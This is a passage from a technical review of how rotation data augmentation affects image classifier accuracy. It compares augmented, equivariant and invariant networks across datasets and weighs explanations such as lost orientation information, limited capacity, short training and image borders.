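Quarter-turn augmentation lowered accuracy on all nine datasets, by 7.7 points on average. The loss ranged from 0.5 points on Food-101 (photographs of dishes) to 14.9 on Office-Home (everyday objects). Rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on average, with results ranging from a gain of 1.3 points on Food-101 to a loss of 4.7 on Caltech-256 (general objects). Hölzl and colleagues write that mild rotation of the equivariant network's training images was the only augmentation to improve accuracy on any dataset, but their figures show the ordinary network improving on both CIFAR-100 and Food-101.

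The loss from quarter-turns was between 7 and 15 points on the six smallest datasets and about 1 point or less on the three largest. But the three largest also seem to have the least obvious "up". MINC-2500 consists of close-ups of materials, PCam of tissue samples, and people often photograph food from above. Nine datasets are too few to separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of having an obvious "up".

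### Networks with built-in symmetry

The equivariant network had a sixth of the ordinary network's parameters and beat it in all 27 paired runs, by 10.3 points on average. Its lead was 27.9 points on aircraft and 1.8 on PCam. Hölzl and colleagues fitted a trend in which the lead shrinks by 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in training images and disappears at about 267,000 images. A similar comparison between two vision transformers gave an average lead of 10.5 points.

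A network can treat all four orientations alike without losing the 7.7 points that the augmented network lost on average. The invariant network's prediction never changes under a quarter-turn, yet it scored an average of 5.3 points above the ordinary network and 13.0 above the augmented one. The exception was SUN397, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, where it scored 8.1 points below the ordinary network, perhaps because the positions of sky, ground and ceiling help to identify a scene.

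Hölzl and colleagues also tested directly whether the equivariant network uses orientation. For each class, its last layer has four sets of weights, W₀ to W₃, one for each block of features, z₀ to z₃. The score for the class is

W₀z₀ + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + W₃z₃

They replaced all four sets of weights with their average, W̄, which turns the score into

W̄(z₀ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃)

The sum in brackets is invariant, so the edited layer cannot use orientation. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points. The original layer correctly classified 12.0% of images that the edited one got wrong, and the reverse happened on 2.8%. The 9.2-point drop probably overstates the value of orientation, because nobody retrained the layer after the edit. The invariant network lacked orientation information from the start and scored 5.0 points below the equivariant one, which is a fairer estimate.

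Pre-training on ImageNet reversed the ranking. After both networks had trained on ImageNet and then adapted to each of the nine datasets, the ordinary network led on all nine, by 2.8 points on average. Some of this lead comes from an odd result on CIFAR-100, where the equivariant network scored 62.5% with pre-training and 75.7% without it. Leaving out CIFAR-100 reduces the average lead to 2.3 points. The ordinary network also has more parameters, which may help when there is plenty of data.

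Averaging the last layer's weights still lowered the pre-trained equivariant network's score by 4.9 points, so orientation remained useful. Hölzl and colleagues give no results for pre-trained networks with rotation augmentation, so the 7.7-point loss applies only to training from scratch.

### Weighing the loss against the gain on rotated images

Hölzl and colleagues report accuracy only on unrotated images. They also measure how often a prediction stays the same after a quarter-turn, which was 66% of the time for the ordinary network, 69% for the equivariant one and 90% for the augmented one. Augmentation therefore made predictions more consistent, as intended, while the equivariant network, which had the best clean accuracy, changed its answers almost as often as the ordinary one. Their advice to avoid heavy rotation augmentation makes sense if all the images are upright, but it doesn't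 follow if they can arrive at any angle.

Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, measured both the accuracy lost on upright images and the accuracy gained on rotated ones. They trained models on images rotated through the full 360 degrees and tested each image at every whole degree. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species) and HAM10000 (skin lesions). The figures are averages over five runs.

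| Dataset | Training | Clean | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 94.0% | 40.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | random rotation | 85.5% | 76.0% | 44.7% |
| CUB-200 | ordinary | 77.4% | 52.5% | 8.1% |
| CUB-200 | random rotation | 69.9% | 70.1% | 41.0% |
| HAM10000 | ordinary | 93.8% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| HAM10000 | random rotation | 93.3% | 90.8% | 82.3% |

On CIFAR-10 and the birds, rotation training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points and raised average-case accuracy by 36 and 18 points, respectively. Training on the rotation with the highest loss reduced clean accuracy far more, to 69.3% on CIFAR-10, and raised worst-case accuracy only to 50.2%. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, worst-of-10 training lowered clean accuracy on the same dataset by about 1 point, but with rotations of no more than 30 degrees.

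Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the share of pictures that arrive rotated. Rotation training gives higher overall accuracy once that share exceeds

loss on upright images / (loss on upright images + gain on rotated images)

Tuggener and colleagues measured both quantities for three sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, again with rotations over the full circle.

| Network | Upright images: ordinary → rotation training | Rotated images: ordinary → rotation training | Break-even share |
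|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% → 59.3% | 43.3% → 58.9% | 40% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.5% → 69.2% | 53.7% → 67.3% | 35% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.9% → 73.6% | 55.2% → 73.0% | 19% |

Tuggener and colleagues give 35.5% as the break-even share for ResNet-18, which doesn't match the accuracies they report. The loss on upright images fell from 10.2 points in the smallest network to 4.3 in the largest. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) reports a smaller loss for VMamba, a newer type of network, whose accuracy fell from 87.96% to 86.50% on a hundred-class version of ImageNet.

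Rotation augmentation also lowered accuracy in 3D shape classification. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), DGCNN, a network that recognises objects from sets of points in space, scored 95.0% with its standard training and 84.7% when wide rotations about all three axes were added. The rotations also made the network more sensitive to noise in the points' positions, and its accuracy on noisy shapes fell from 87.3% to 72.0%.

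### Training length and settings

Hölzl and colleagues may have put their augmented networks at a disadvantage by training them for the same number of epochs, or passes through the training set, as the ordinary networks. They used 300 epochs for Oxford Pets, 90 for Office-Home and 30 for PCam. If the program picks the four quarter-turns equally often, the augmented network trains on each Office-Home photograph upright in only 22 or 23 epochs, compared with all 90 for the ordinary network. Office-Home also had the largest drop in performance on upright images.

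The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another possible handicap. Hölzl and colleagues found that the networks with built-in symmetry needed a rate about three times the ordinary network's, and adjusted it accordingly. They report no separate adjustment for rotation augmentation.

Longer training can help a great deal. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), augmentation made an ordinary transformer as data-efficient as an equivariant one after thousands of epochs, but augmentation made no difference with a single epoch over a very large dataset. These experiments used simulations of moving objects rather than photographs.

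But experiments by Tuggener and colleagues suggest that more epochs would not remove the loss on small sets of photographs. They trained several convolutional networks for 3,000 epochs on Oxford Pets, ten times as long as Hölzl and colleagues did, and for 1,000 on Stanford Cars. The networks averaged 74.1% on upright pets and 86.7% on upright cars with ordinary training, compared with 60.3% and 61.8% over all angles with rotation training. Accuracy after rotation training hardly varied with the angle, so the upright scores must have been close to these averages, which puts the losses at about 14 and 25 points. These networks had to learn rotations through all angles, which is harder than learning four quarter-turns. Extra epochs might therefore shrink the 7.7-point loss considerably, but probably not to zero.

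Averaging a network's weights over the later part of training may also help. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) applied this to networks trained with quarter-turn augmentation. Averaging improved their consistency across orientations more than their accuracy, though the two tended to improve together.

The baseline also matters. Hölzl and colleagues added rotation to a recipe that already included cropping and flipping, whereas *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) compared seven kinds of augmentation with none. All seven raised accuracy on the test set, and affine transforms, which include rotation, scaling and shear, raised it most. Some of that benefit may come from more varied training images, which cropping and flipping already provide.

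### Images without a natural upright

Rotation should be harmless for images that have no correct way up, such as tissue seen through a microscope. *Improved Breast Cancer Diagnosis through Transfer Learning* (2023) assumes this when it applies quarter-turns to breast tissue images. The skin-lesion results of Gandikota and colleagues are consistent with this, since rotation training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. However, it improved neither average-case nor worst-case accuracy. The ordinary network already scored 91.7% on rotated lesions, presumably because its training photographs showed lesions at all angles.

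*Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) introduced PCam, a dataset of tissue patches with no detectable orientation bias. As expected, quarter-turns made little difference in experiments by Hölzl and colleagues, lowering performance by 0.7 points, about as much as it varied between seeds. Surprisingly, rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered performance by 4.6 points, even though they turn the images less.

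Orientation can hardly explain the loss. Rotations by arbitrary angles also blur an image and cut off its corners, and PCam images are only 96 pixels wide, so the blur might hide details of the cells. But the same rotations raised the invariant network's accuracy by 1.0 point, so they don't harm every network. The standard deviation across seeds was about 2 points with these rotations, compared with about 0.5 without them, so three runs are too few to tell how large the loss is.

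*Rotation Invariant Transformer for Recognizing Object in UAVs* (2023) reports a similar loss on drone photographs, where the task is to find the same object in other pictures. Adding rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered the share of searches with a correct first result by 5.0 points, and mean average precision, which scores the whole ranked list, by 4.9 points.

Studies of other overhead and microscope images report gains. In *An Open-source Tool for Hyperspectral Image Augmentation in Tensorflow* (2020), 90-degree rotation raised test accuracy on satellite images from 87.7% to 90.0%. Training accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.8%, which suggests the network relied less on peculiarities of its training images. *Evaluating the Label Efficiency of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Multi-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2022) reports a gain of 1.3 points in F1, a measure that combines missed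 cases and false alarms, on 62 types of land use, but rotation was only one of the transforms added.

*The effectiveness of data augmentation* (2021) found that rotation raised accuracy on microscope images of porous films from 86% to 92%, while shear and scaling lowered it. Shear distorts the shape of the pores and scaling changes their size, and both shape and size may help identify the material. Reflection lowered accuracy by about 10 points, which is harder to explain because a mirrored film should look as natural as a rotated one.

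Radio galaxies appear in the sky at any angle, and *Feature Guided Training and Rotational Standardisation* (2023) found that methods that account for rotation classify them far better than those that ignore it. Augmentation also did better than turning every galaxy to a standard orientation before classifying it.

A subject with no natural upright can still produce a dataset with an orientation bias. Satellites pass over the ground in certain directions, so *SatDepth* (2025) uses rotation to even out a very unbalanced set of viewing angles. *Automatic Classification of Cancerous Tissue in Laserendomicroscopy Images of the Oral Cavity* (2017) notes that a physician's usual hand position may leave a trace in the images, so it uses rotated copies in training but not in testing.

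Ordinary training may also fail to cover all orientations adequately. In *Robustness Analysis of USmorph* (2025), a galaxy classifier trained without special treatment of rotation lost significant accuracy on rotated galaxies, though it did about as well on unrotated ones as a classifier trained with such treatment. Augmentation reduces this risk but does not remove it. Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues point out in *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) that, for tissue images, augmentation does not guarantee the same output when the input rotates.

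### Losses in individual classes

Accuracy on single classes can fall sharply even when average accuracy changes little. The best-known evidence concerns cropping, not rotation. Random resized cropping, a standard part of ImageNet training, cuts a random rectangle out of a photograph and enlarges it to full size. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that this cropping lowered accuracy on some classes by as much as 22 points, with no clear pattern.

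In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) tried to explain such losses, which earlier work had put at up to 20 points. They trained ResNet-50 with ten strengths of cropping. At the strongest setting, which is also the usual one, a crop can keep as little as 8% of the photograph. For the 50 classes with the largest losses, accuracy at that setting was on average about 5 points below each class's best at any setting.

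Most of this loss came from the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even if it shows several objects or fits two almost identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When Kirichenko and colleagues used labels that allow several correct answers, the average loss for the same 50 classes fell from 5 points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11 points. Strong cropping had reduced accuracy on "barn spider" from 63% to 47% on the original labels, but it gave the best result for that class on the new ones.

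The remaining losses arise because cropping can make one class look like another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to label wheels as cars. Among the most affected classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between objects that often appear together. Another 16% were between classes that are practically the same, and the other 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

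This explains why earlier researchers made matters worse when they stopped cropping the classes that had lost accuracy, such as "wheel". Average accuracy on the 50 affected classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the cropping for classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car". Doing this for 50 classes raised accuracy on the affected classes to 56.3% and lowered overall accuracy only from 76.8% to 76.7%. Milder cropping for every class would have raised accuracy on the affected classes further, to 59.1%, but lowered overall accuracy to 74.7%.

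Their test closest to rotation used RandAugment, which mixes shifts and other geometric transforms with colour changes. Stronger RandAugment raised a vision transformer's average accuracy by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points. Many of the new confusions were between classes that differ in colour or texture, so the geometric transforms may not be the main cause of the drop.

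Later work shows that the size of these effects depends on the dataset. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) applied increasingly strong cropping to small images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy on sandals was still rising when the crop removed 36% of the width and height. Accuracy on coats began to fall at 10% and was near zero at 43%. A Swin vision transformer tolerated stronger cropping than the convolutional networks.

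Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, found wide gaps in accuracy between classes even without augmentation. Adding cropping widened the range of class accuracies by only 0.5 to 1 point on four smaller datasets, and narrowed it by 3 points on ImageNet. Their remedy gives classes with low accuracy more weight during training. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on the worst class from 84.4% to 85.8%.

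None of these studies measures how rotation alone affects each class. By the same reasoning as for cars and wheels, rotation should do the most harm to classes that differ mainly in orientation, such as the digits 6 and 9. Learning a separate range of rotations for each class might avoid this. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) tried this on ten classes from CIFAR-100. The method mostly learned wider ranges for classes that look similar at any angle, though it learned little rotation for clocks and more than expected for the sea. It reached 72.5% accuracy, while a method that learned a single range for all ten classes reached 77.6%.

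## Why rotation training can cost accuracy

The loss of accuracy on upright images has several possible causes. Rotation training may make the network discard useful information about orientation. It may also require more learning than the network's capacity or training time allows. Finally, if the network trains on images with black corners and blur, unrotated photographs may become unusual inputs. A larger network would help if capacity is the problem, longer training if time is, and a better fill if the corners are, but none of these would restore the lost orientation information.

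### Orientation as a clue to the label

Rotation training discards useful information only if the images have preferred orientations, those orientations help predict the labels, and the training stops the network from using them. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) examines all three conditions. It distinguishes orientation bias from labels that change under rotation, as with an arrow sign. Photographs show baseballs at every angle, for example, but usually show coffee mugs with the handle at the side. When the images have such a bias, augmentation can reduce accuracy even if every label stays correct.

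The test that Hölzl and colleagues used to measure orientation bias comes from this paper. A small network learns to tell untouched images from randomly rotated ones, with equal numbers of each, and its accuracy on new images is the score. Without orientation bias the two kinds look alike, and accuracy stays near 50%. If there are r possible orientations, and a share θᵢ of the original images has orientation i, the best possible accuracy is

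m = 1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θᵢ)

Suppose 90% of a set of photographs are upright and 3.33% are in each of the other three quarter-turn orientations. Then r is 4 and 1/r is 0.25. The upright photographs contribute min(0.25, 0.9) = 0.25 to the sum and the other three orientations contribute 0.1 in total, so m = 1 − 0.35/2 = 0.825. The best strategy is to label every upright picture "original" and every other picture "rotated". This mislabels the quarter of the rotated half that ends up upright (12.5% of all pictures) and the tenth of the original half that was not upright (5%). If every photograph were upright, m would be 0.875. The formula assumes that each picture has a recognisable orientation and that the network learns to recognise it perfectly, so a real score can be lower.

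Handwritten 6s and 9s can fit either of the two problems that Lawrence and colleagues separate. If an upside-down 6 counts as a 9, rotation changes the label. Lawrence and colleagues instead treat it as a 6 that looks like a 9, so the label stays fixed and the digit has a preferred orientation. Either way, a network trained on all four quarter-turns gets almost the same shapes under two labels, with no sign of which way up the page was. If the shapes matched exactly, the network would get about half of the 6s and 9s wrong, which would lower accuracy by about 10 points because they make up about a fifth of the digits. But accuracy on upright MNIST digits fell only from 98.8% with ordinary training to 97.6% with quarter-turns, so the network must have found other differences between the two shapes. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, a method that learned one rotation range for all ten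 digits also lost accuracy because the range was too wide for 6s and 9s.

A preferred orientation doesn't help predict the label if every class shares it. Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a second test, which measures how well orientation alone predicts the label. An untrained network with built-in equivariance estimates how each object is turned, and another model predicts the label from that estimate. On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes in 40 classes, these predictions were right 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the shapes were randomly rotated. For three properties of small molecules, random rotation raised the prediction error by only 2 to 5%, so orientation was little help in predicting them.

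Accuracy on untouched ModelNet40 shapes was 78.1% with ordinary training and 62.0% with rotation training. But on QM7b, a set of 7,211 molecules, rotation training roughly halved the error in predicting the dipole moment (which describes how charge is distributed), even though a network could tell original molecules from rotated ones about 90% of the time. Strong orientation bias is therefore not enough to make augmentation harmful. Most of these experiments use point clouds, which are sets of 3D positions, and MNIST is the only image collection among the main results.

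Augmentation may help on a biased dataset because the parts of an object point in more directions than the whole. On QM9, another set of molecules, the network distinguished original from rotated with 98.3% accuracy for whole molecules and 65.9% for small groups of neighbouring atoms. On ModelNet40, accuracy was 96.6% for whole shapes and 55.6% for ten neighbouring points. A network that learns to recognise a part at every angle can then recognise it wherever it occurs. Lawrence and colleagues did not show that this causes the benefit, but the idea carries over naturally to photographs, where edges and patches of fur appear at all angles even if the animals are upright.

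The accuracy loss also depends on the size of the rotation. Training on all four quarter-turns in equal proportions removes any connection between orientation and label, whereas rotations of up to 30 degrees keep the sky near the top and the ground near the bottom. If lost information is the cause, mild rotation should reduce accuracy much less than quarter-turns. It did in the experiments by Hölzl and colleagues, where the average loss was 2.0 points with mild rotation and 7.7 points with quarter-turns.

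### When augmentation helps or hurts a regression

Lawrence and colleagues also derive the exact effect of augmentation for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features plus noise. Suppose that d₀ of the features are invariant and the correct answer depends only on those. Training on every rotated copy of every example then has the same result as deleting the other d − d₀ features.

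With more examples than features, deleting them always helps. For n examples and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on new examples, apart from the noise itself, is

without augmentation: σ²d / (n − d − 1)

with augmentation: σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1)

With a noise variance of 1, 101 examples, 50 features and 10 invariant features, the error is 50/50 = 1.0 without augmentation and 10/90 = 0.11 with it. Each weight the regression estimates picks up some of the noise, and augmentation reduces the number of weights from 50 to 10. This holds even if the dataset has a strong orientation bias.

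Averaging predictions over rotated copies only at test time is less reliable. In the same example, its error is at least 10/50 = 0.2, and the error can grow without limit if the invariant features are strongly correlated with the other features.

In the paper's second case, d is greater than n, so the model has more adjustable weights than training examples, as neural networks usually do. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the regression chooses the smallest. Features that change under rotation can be useful here. In upright photographs, the invariant feature "there is sky in the picture" usually occurs with "the top of the picture is blue", which changes under rotation. Ordinary regression can use both features, but augmented regression can use only the invariant one.

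Lawrence and colleagues prove that this can make augmentation worse. They assume that there are more invariant features than examples, and that some of these features are each paired with a correlated non-invariant feature. When the correlations are strong and there are fewer pairs than examples, both methods are right on average, but the augmented predictions vary more from one training set to another, so their average error is larger. This happens even though every label is correct and the right answer depends only on invariant features.

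Augmentation can hurt a regression even when the data have no orientation bias. Regression error peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples, because the weights that fit the noise become very large. Suppose there are 100 examples and 500 uncorrelated features, the noise has variance 1, and the squares of the true weights add up to 1. Ordinary regression then has an error of 1.05. If only 110 of the features are invariant, augmentation effectively limits the regression to those 110, which is close to the number of examples, and the error rises to about 10.

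These results show that augmentation can lower accuracy even when every label is correct. But they can't be used to predict how many points an image classifier will lose, because a regression has fixed features and a neural network learns its own.

### Limited capacity

Accuracy may also fall because a network with a fixed number of units has to share them between upright and rotated objects, leaving fewer for telling one breed of dog from another. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) proves a related result for a much simpler type of model.

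Their starting point is the cosine of the angle between two directions in space, x and y:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃

Rotating both directions together leaves this sum unchanged. A model with room for only two products can do no better than x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, or a rotated version of it. This ignores one axis, so the model's answer changes when the two directions rotate together. If the model must treat all orientations alike, the two products are useless and it can only give the same answer for every input.

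More generally, a symmetry sorts the directions that a model can use into blocks, and a symmetric model must use all of a block or none of it. For functions of a direction in space, the blocks contain 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Suppose that each direction carries a signal of 1 in the first block, 0.64 in the second, 0.36 in the third and 0.20 in the fourth, and that the model has a budget of six directions. An unrestricted model takes the six strongest, which include two of the five in the third block:

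1 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 = 3.64

A symmetric model can't use only two of the five directions in a block. Its best choice is the first two blocks, which carry 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92 and leave two units of the budget unused. Symmetry therefore increases log loss by (3.64 − 2.92)/(2σ²), or 0.36 if the noise has variance 1. With a budget of four or nine, the strongest directions form complete blocks, so symmetry adds no loss.

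This calculation assumes unlimited data, orientations that are all equally common, and perfect training. More data and longer training therefore cannot remove the price.

The theorem covers bilinear predictors, which compare two inputs by multiplying their features, and single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare pairs of items such as image patches. Applying it to image classifiers requires a fairly long inference. A classifier takes one image at a time, and a single unit can compute some invariant quantities of one input without needing a whole block. In a deep network, earlier layers may also make it possible to avoid the limit on any one head. The proof also excludes rotations in a plane without reflections, the kind that turn a photograph.

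The theorem's penalty applies only to a model that has to be perfectly symmetric, whereas augmentation lets the network fit some orientations better than others. In the example, a model trained on all rotations could still learn the unsymmetrical solution, which has a value of 3.64. The theorem therefore better explains why a small augmented network might keep some inconsistency between angles than why it would lose accuracy on upright pictures.

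Other evidence on capacity is indirect. In *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022), smaller networks learned less invariance from augmentation than larger ones, but the data were artificial wave signals. In *RandAugment* (2019), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues trained networks of seven widths on CIFAR-10 and found that wider networks did best with stronger distortions. Limited capacity in narrow networks would explain this. But wide networks may also overfit more and so benefit more from varied training images, and rotation was only one of the 14 possible augmentation operations.

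### Short training and image borders

Augmentation gives a network more distinct images to learn in the same number of training steps, so it may still be undertrained when training stops. In *Greedy Policy Search* (2020), the best distortions for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were so strong that longer training was essential, and every network trained for 2,000 epochs. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) compared rotation augmentation with networks modified to handle rotation, using the same number of parameters for both. Augmentation needed more training but reached similar accuracy.

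Results from physics are less consistent. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* reports that training for many epochs makes augmentation as data-efficient as built-in symmetry. It also reports that when fresh data were practically unlimited, the equivariant transformer did better at every computing budget across a thousandfold range. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) trained networks to predict the forces between atoms, using 1% of the data for 100 epochs. Late in training, ordinary networks with augmentation kept improving, while those without it had begun to fall behind the earlier trend. However, the equivariant networks' lead over the augmented ones still grew with more computation. Neither study measures how much augmentation reduces accuracy on upright photographs.

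The explanation based on borders is easier to test. If a network loses accuracy because untouched images lack the black edges in its training images, the loss should shrink when all images have black edges. In one experiment, Engstrom and colleagues put a wide black margin around every picture. On CIFAR-10, rotation training lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points with the margin (from 91.8% to 91.5%) and by 2.6 points without it. On ImageNet, the loss was 9.0 points with the margin (from 73.6% to 64.6%) and 10.0 without it. Black edges therefore explain most of the small loss on CIFAR-10 but little of the large loss on ImageNet.

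Quarter-turns lowered accuracy by 7.7 points in the experiments by Hölzl and colleagues. Borders and blur cannot explain this drop, because quarter-turns produce neither. Still, voting over transformed copies of each image recovered 6.5 of the 10 points lost on ImageNet without retraining. The network could evidently recognise many of the objects it got wrong when they appeared in a familiar form.

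### What would tell the explanations apart

The table shows what should happen to the loss on upright images if each explanation were the whole story.

| Explanation | Larger network | Longer training | More data | Quarter-turns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost orientation information | remains | remains | shrinks if other clues are enough | remains |
| Limited capacity | shrinks | remains | remains | remains |
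| Short training | may shrink | shrinks | shrinks if the number of epochs stays the same | remains |
| Borders and blur | remains | remains | remains | disappears |

The prediction about larger networks has had the clearest test. In the ImageNet experiments by Tuggener and colleagues, the accuracy loss shrank from 10.2 points in the smallest of three ResNets to 4.3 in the largest. This is consistent with limited capacity as the cause, and it makes lost information an unlikely explanation for most of the loss in the smallest network. But short training could also explain the result, because larger networks often learn more in a given number of epochs. Chlon and Chlon's theory predicts that the loss rises and falls as the budget grows, but three network sizes are too few to test for this pattern.

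Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 run lost no clean accuracy, although it used the same network and the same range of transforms as plain augmentation. The network therefore had enough capacity to handle both upright and tilted pictures, and rotations of up to 30 degrees had not removed any information it needed. Its training images also had black corners, so these cannot have made plain augmentation's loss of accuracy unavoidable. The remaining explanation is how the network was trained in the plain run. This reasoning doesn't extend to rotations through the full circle, which demand more of a network and remove more information.

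Chlon and Chlon use similar reasoning to separate limited capacity from poor training. They fit the best symmetric model of a given size by hand and compare it with the trained model. If the trained model is asymmetric and has a lower loss, limited capacity can explain the asymmetry. In one experiment with ten units, the trained attention head was asymmetric and had a higher loss than the best symmetric one (0.150 against 0.138), so training had missed a better solution.

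Tuggener and colleagues trained for at least 1,000 epochs and still found accuracy losses of about 14 points on pets and 25 on cars, so short training is unlikely to fully explain the losses on small sets of photographs. They did not report how the losses changed during training, so the losses may have been larger at first.

If lost information is the cause, built-in invariance should lower accuracy about as much as augmentation does, because a network with built-in invariance can't use orientation either. Lawrence and colleagues prove that such a network ends up with exactly the same weights however one turns the individual training examples. The drops were similar on ModelNet40, where a network with built-in symmetry scored 60.1%, compared with 62.0% with augmentation and 78.1% with ordinary training. On MNIST, built-in symmetry lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and augmentation by 1.2. *Do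 We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* has a similar result for shapes in ten classes, where DGCNN scored 93.4% and a version with built-in symmetry 87.4%.

Results on photographs are harder to interpret. The invariant network of Hölzl and colleagues beat the ordinary one on eight of nine datasets, but built-in symmetry helps a network learn from few examples, and that benefit could hide a loss of information. The gap between their equivariant and invariant networks is a better guide to that loss, because both have the benefit.

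On tissue samples, food and close-ups of materials, this gap was between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and quarter-turn augmentation lowered accuracy by about 1 point or less. On pets, aircraft, household objects, general objects and scenes, the gap was between 7 and 11 points, and augmentation lowered accuracy by between 9 and 15. CIFAR-100 fits this pattern less well, with a gap of 2.2 points and a drop in accuracy of 7.3. Across all nine datasets, the correlation between the gap and the drop is 0.88, so lost information probably accounts for a large part of the drop. This evidence is weaker because the three datasets with the smallest gaps are also the three largest, and short training could produce much the same pattern.

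Hölzl and colleagues blame "optimization interference" in networks of limited capacity. The number of parameters can't be the problem, because their invariant network had about a sixth as many as the augmented one and scored 13 points higher on average. But their measurements of the networks' internal features suggest that augmentation is an inefficient way to learn a symmetry. After training with quarter-turns, the ordinary network had learned to give consistent answers without organising its features by orientation. It gave the same answer for 90% of turned images, but a simple linear rule could account for only 37% of the variation in its features when the image turned, compared with 28% without augmentation and 96% for the equivariant network.

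The effect of more data is the hardest to predict, because augmentation can both help and hurt accuracy. It reduces overfitting, and *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) found that this benefit fades as the training set grows. The net loss on upright images could therefore increase with more data even if the underlying harm stayed the same. But Cubuk and colleagues found that the best strength of distortion on CIFAR-10 rose with training set size. They suggest that strong distortions of a small dataset may obscure what the network is supposed to learn.

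None of these studies uses only quarter-turns and varies network size, training length and the amount of data separately on the same photographs. Such an experiment would separate the effect of limited capacity from that of short training. To isolate the effect of lost orientation information, researchers could give the network the angle of each training image as an extra input, and an angle of zero for upright test images. The network would still have to learn every rotated copy with the same number of units and training steps, but its input would include the information needed to identify the original orientation. Any accuracy it regained on upright images would directly measure how much it had lost because that information was missing.

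## Whether learned invariance carries over to new images, classes and viewpoints

The evidence mostly suggests that a network trained on rotated copies of its images learns to tolerate rotation in pictures like those it trained on, not that rotation never changes what a picture shows. Some tolerance carries over to unfamiliar images, but it tends to weaken as they become less like the training set, and rare classes benefit little from rotated examples of common ones. Rotating a flat picture also can't provide a view of the object from behind.

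### When a symmetric loss gives a symmetric model

Augmented training averages the loss over the rotated copies of each image. Lyle and colleagues prove that this is enough to make a linear model invariant to rotation if the loss is strictly convex. A linear model's output is a weighted sum of the pixels, and a strictly convex loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

An example with a two-pixel picture shows why this works. Suppose the only transform swaps the pixels, and the correct output is 2 for both the picture (1, 0) and its swapped copy. With weights of 3 and 1, the model outputs 3 for the picture and 1 for the copy, so both squared errors are 1. Weights of 1 and 3 reverse the outputs and give the same squared errors. With weights of 2 and 2, the midpoint between these two sets, the model outputs 2 both times and has no error.

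Transforming the weights doesn't change the augmented loss, so the best weights and their transformed copies are equally good. On a bowl-shaped loss, the midpoint between two different, equally good points is better than either, so the best weights must equal their transformed copies. With weights of 2 and 2, the output is 2(x₁ + x₂), which is the same for any picture and its swapped copy, even if the model has never trained on anything similar.

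The proof assumes that the images span the space of possible images. In MNIST the corner pixels are always black, so the loss doesn't depend on their weights. Even a linear model trained on rotated digits could therefore respond differently to rotated copies of an image that fills the corners.

The argument fails for deep networks because their loss has many separate minima, and averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one. To see what happens in practice, Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks, which lack the local filters of convolutional ones, on either MNIST or FashionMNIST with random quarter-turns. They measured how much the outputs varied across the four orientations of each test image.

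The variation became small on images from the dataset used in training. But as the MNIST network became more consistent on digits, it became less consistent on clothing. The variation also differed much more between random seeds on the unfamiliar dataset, as one would expect if training had done little to determine the network's behaviour there.

Lyle and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error for new images from the same source. The limit depends partly on how far training moves the network from a distribution fixed in advance. Averaging the network's outputs over all rotated copies of an image can lower the limit, because many different networks become identical once averaged. Augmentation leaves the limit the same as for ordinary training, but it may still reduce the actual error, which the limit doesn't determine.

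### Tolerance for typical photographs

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, distinguish full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its transformed copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns similar to those in its training set.

They studied one-pixel shifts and small changes of size, which raise the same question as rotation. Standard ImageNet training crops photographs at random, so a network is as likely to train on a given crop as on one shifted by a pixel. The network therefore has ample opportunity to learn that such a shift doesn't matter.

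Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, without searching for shifts that would fool them. When they moved a random crop by one pixel diagonally, one version of ResNet-50 changed its label for 6% of the photographs. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the same network changed its label for 20%. A version from a different software package changed its label for 14% in the first test and 29% in the second.

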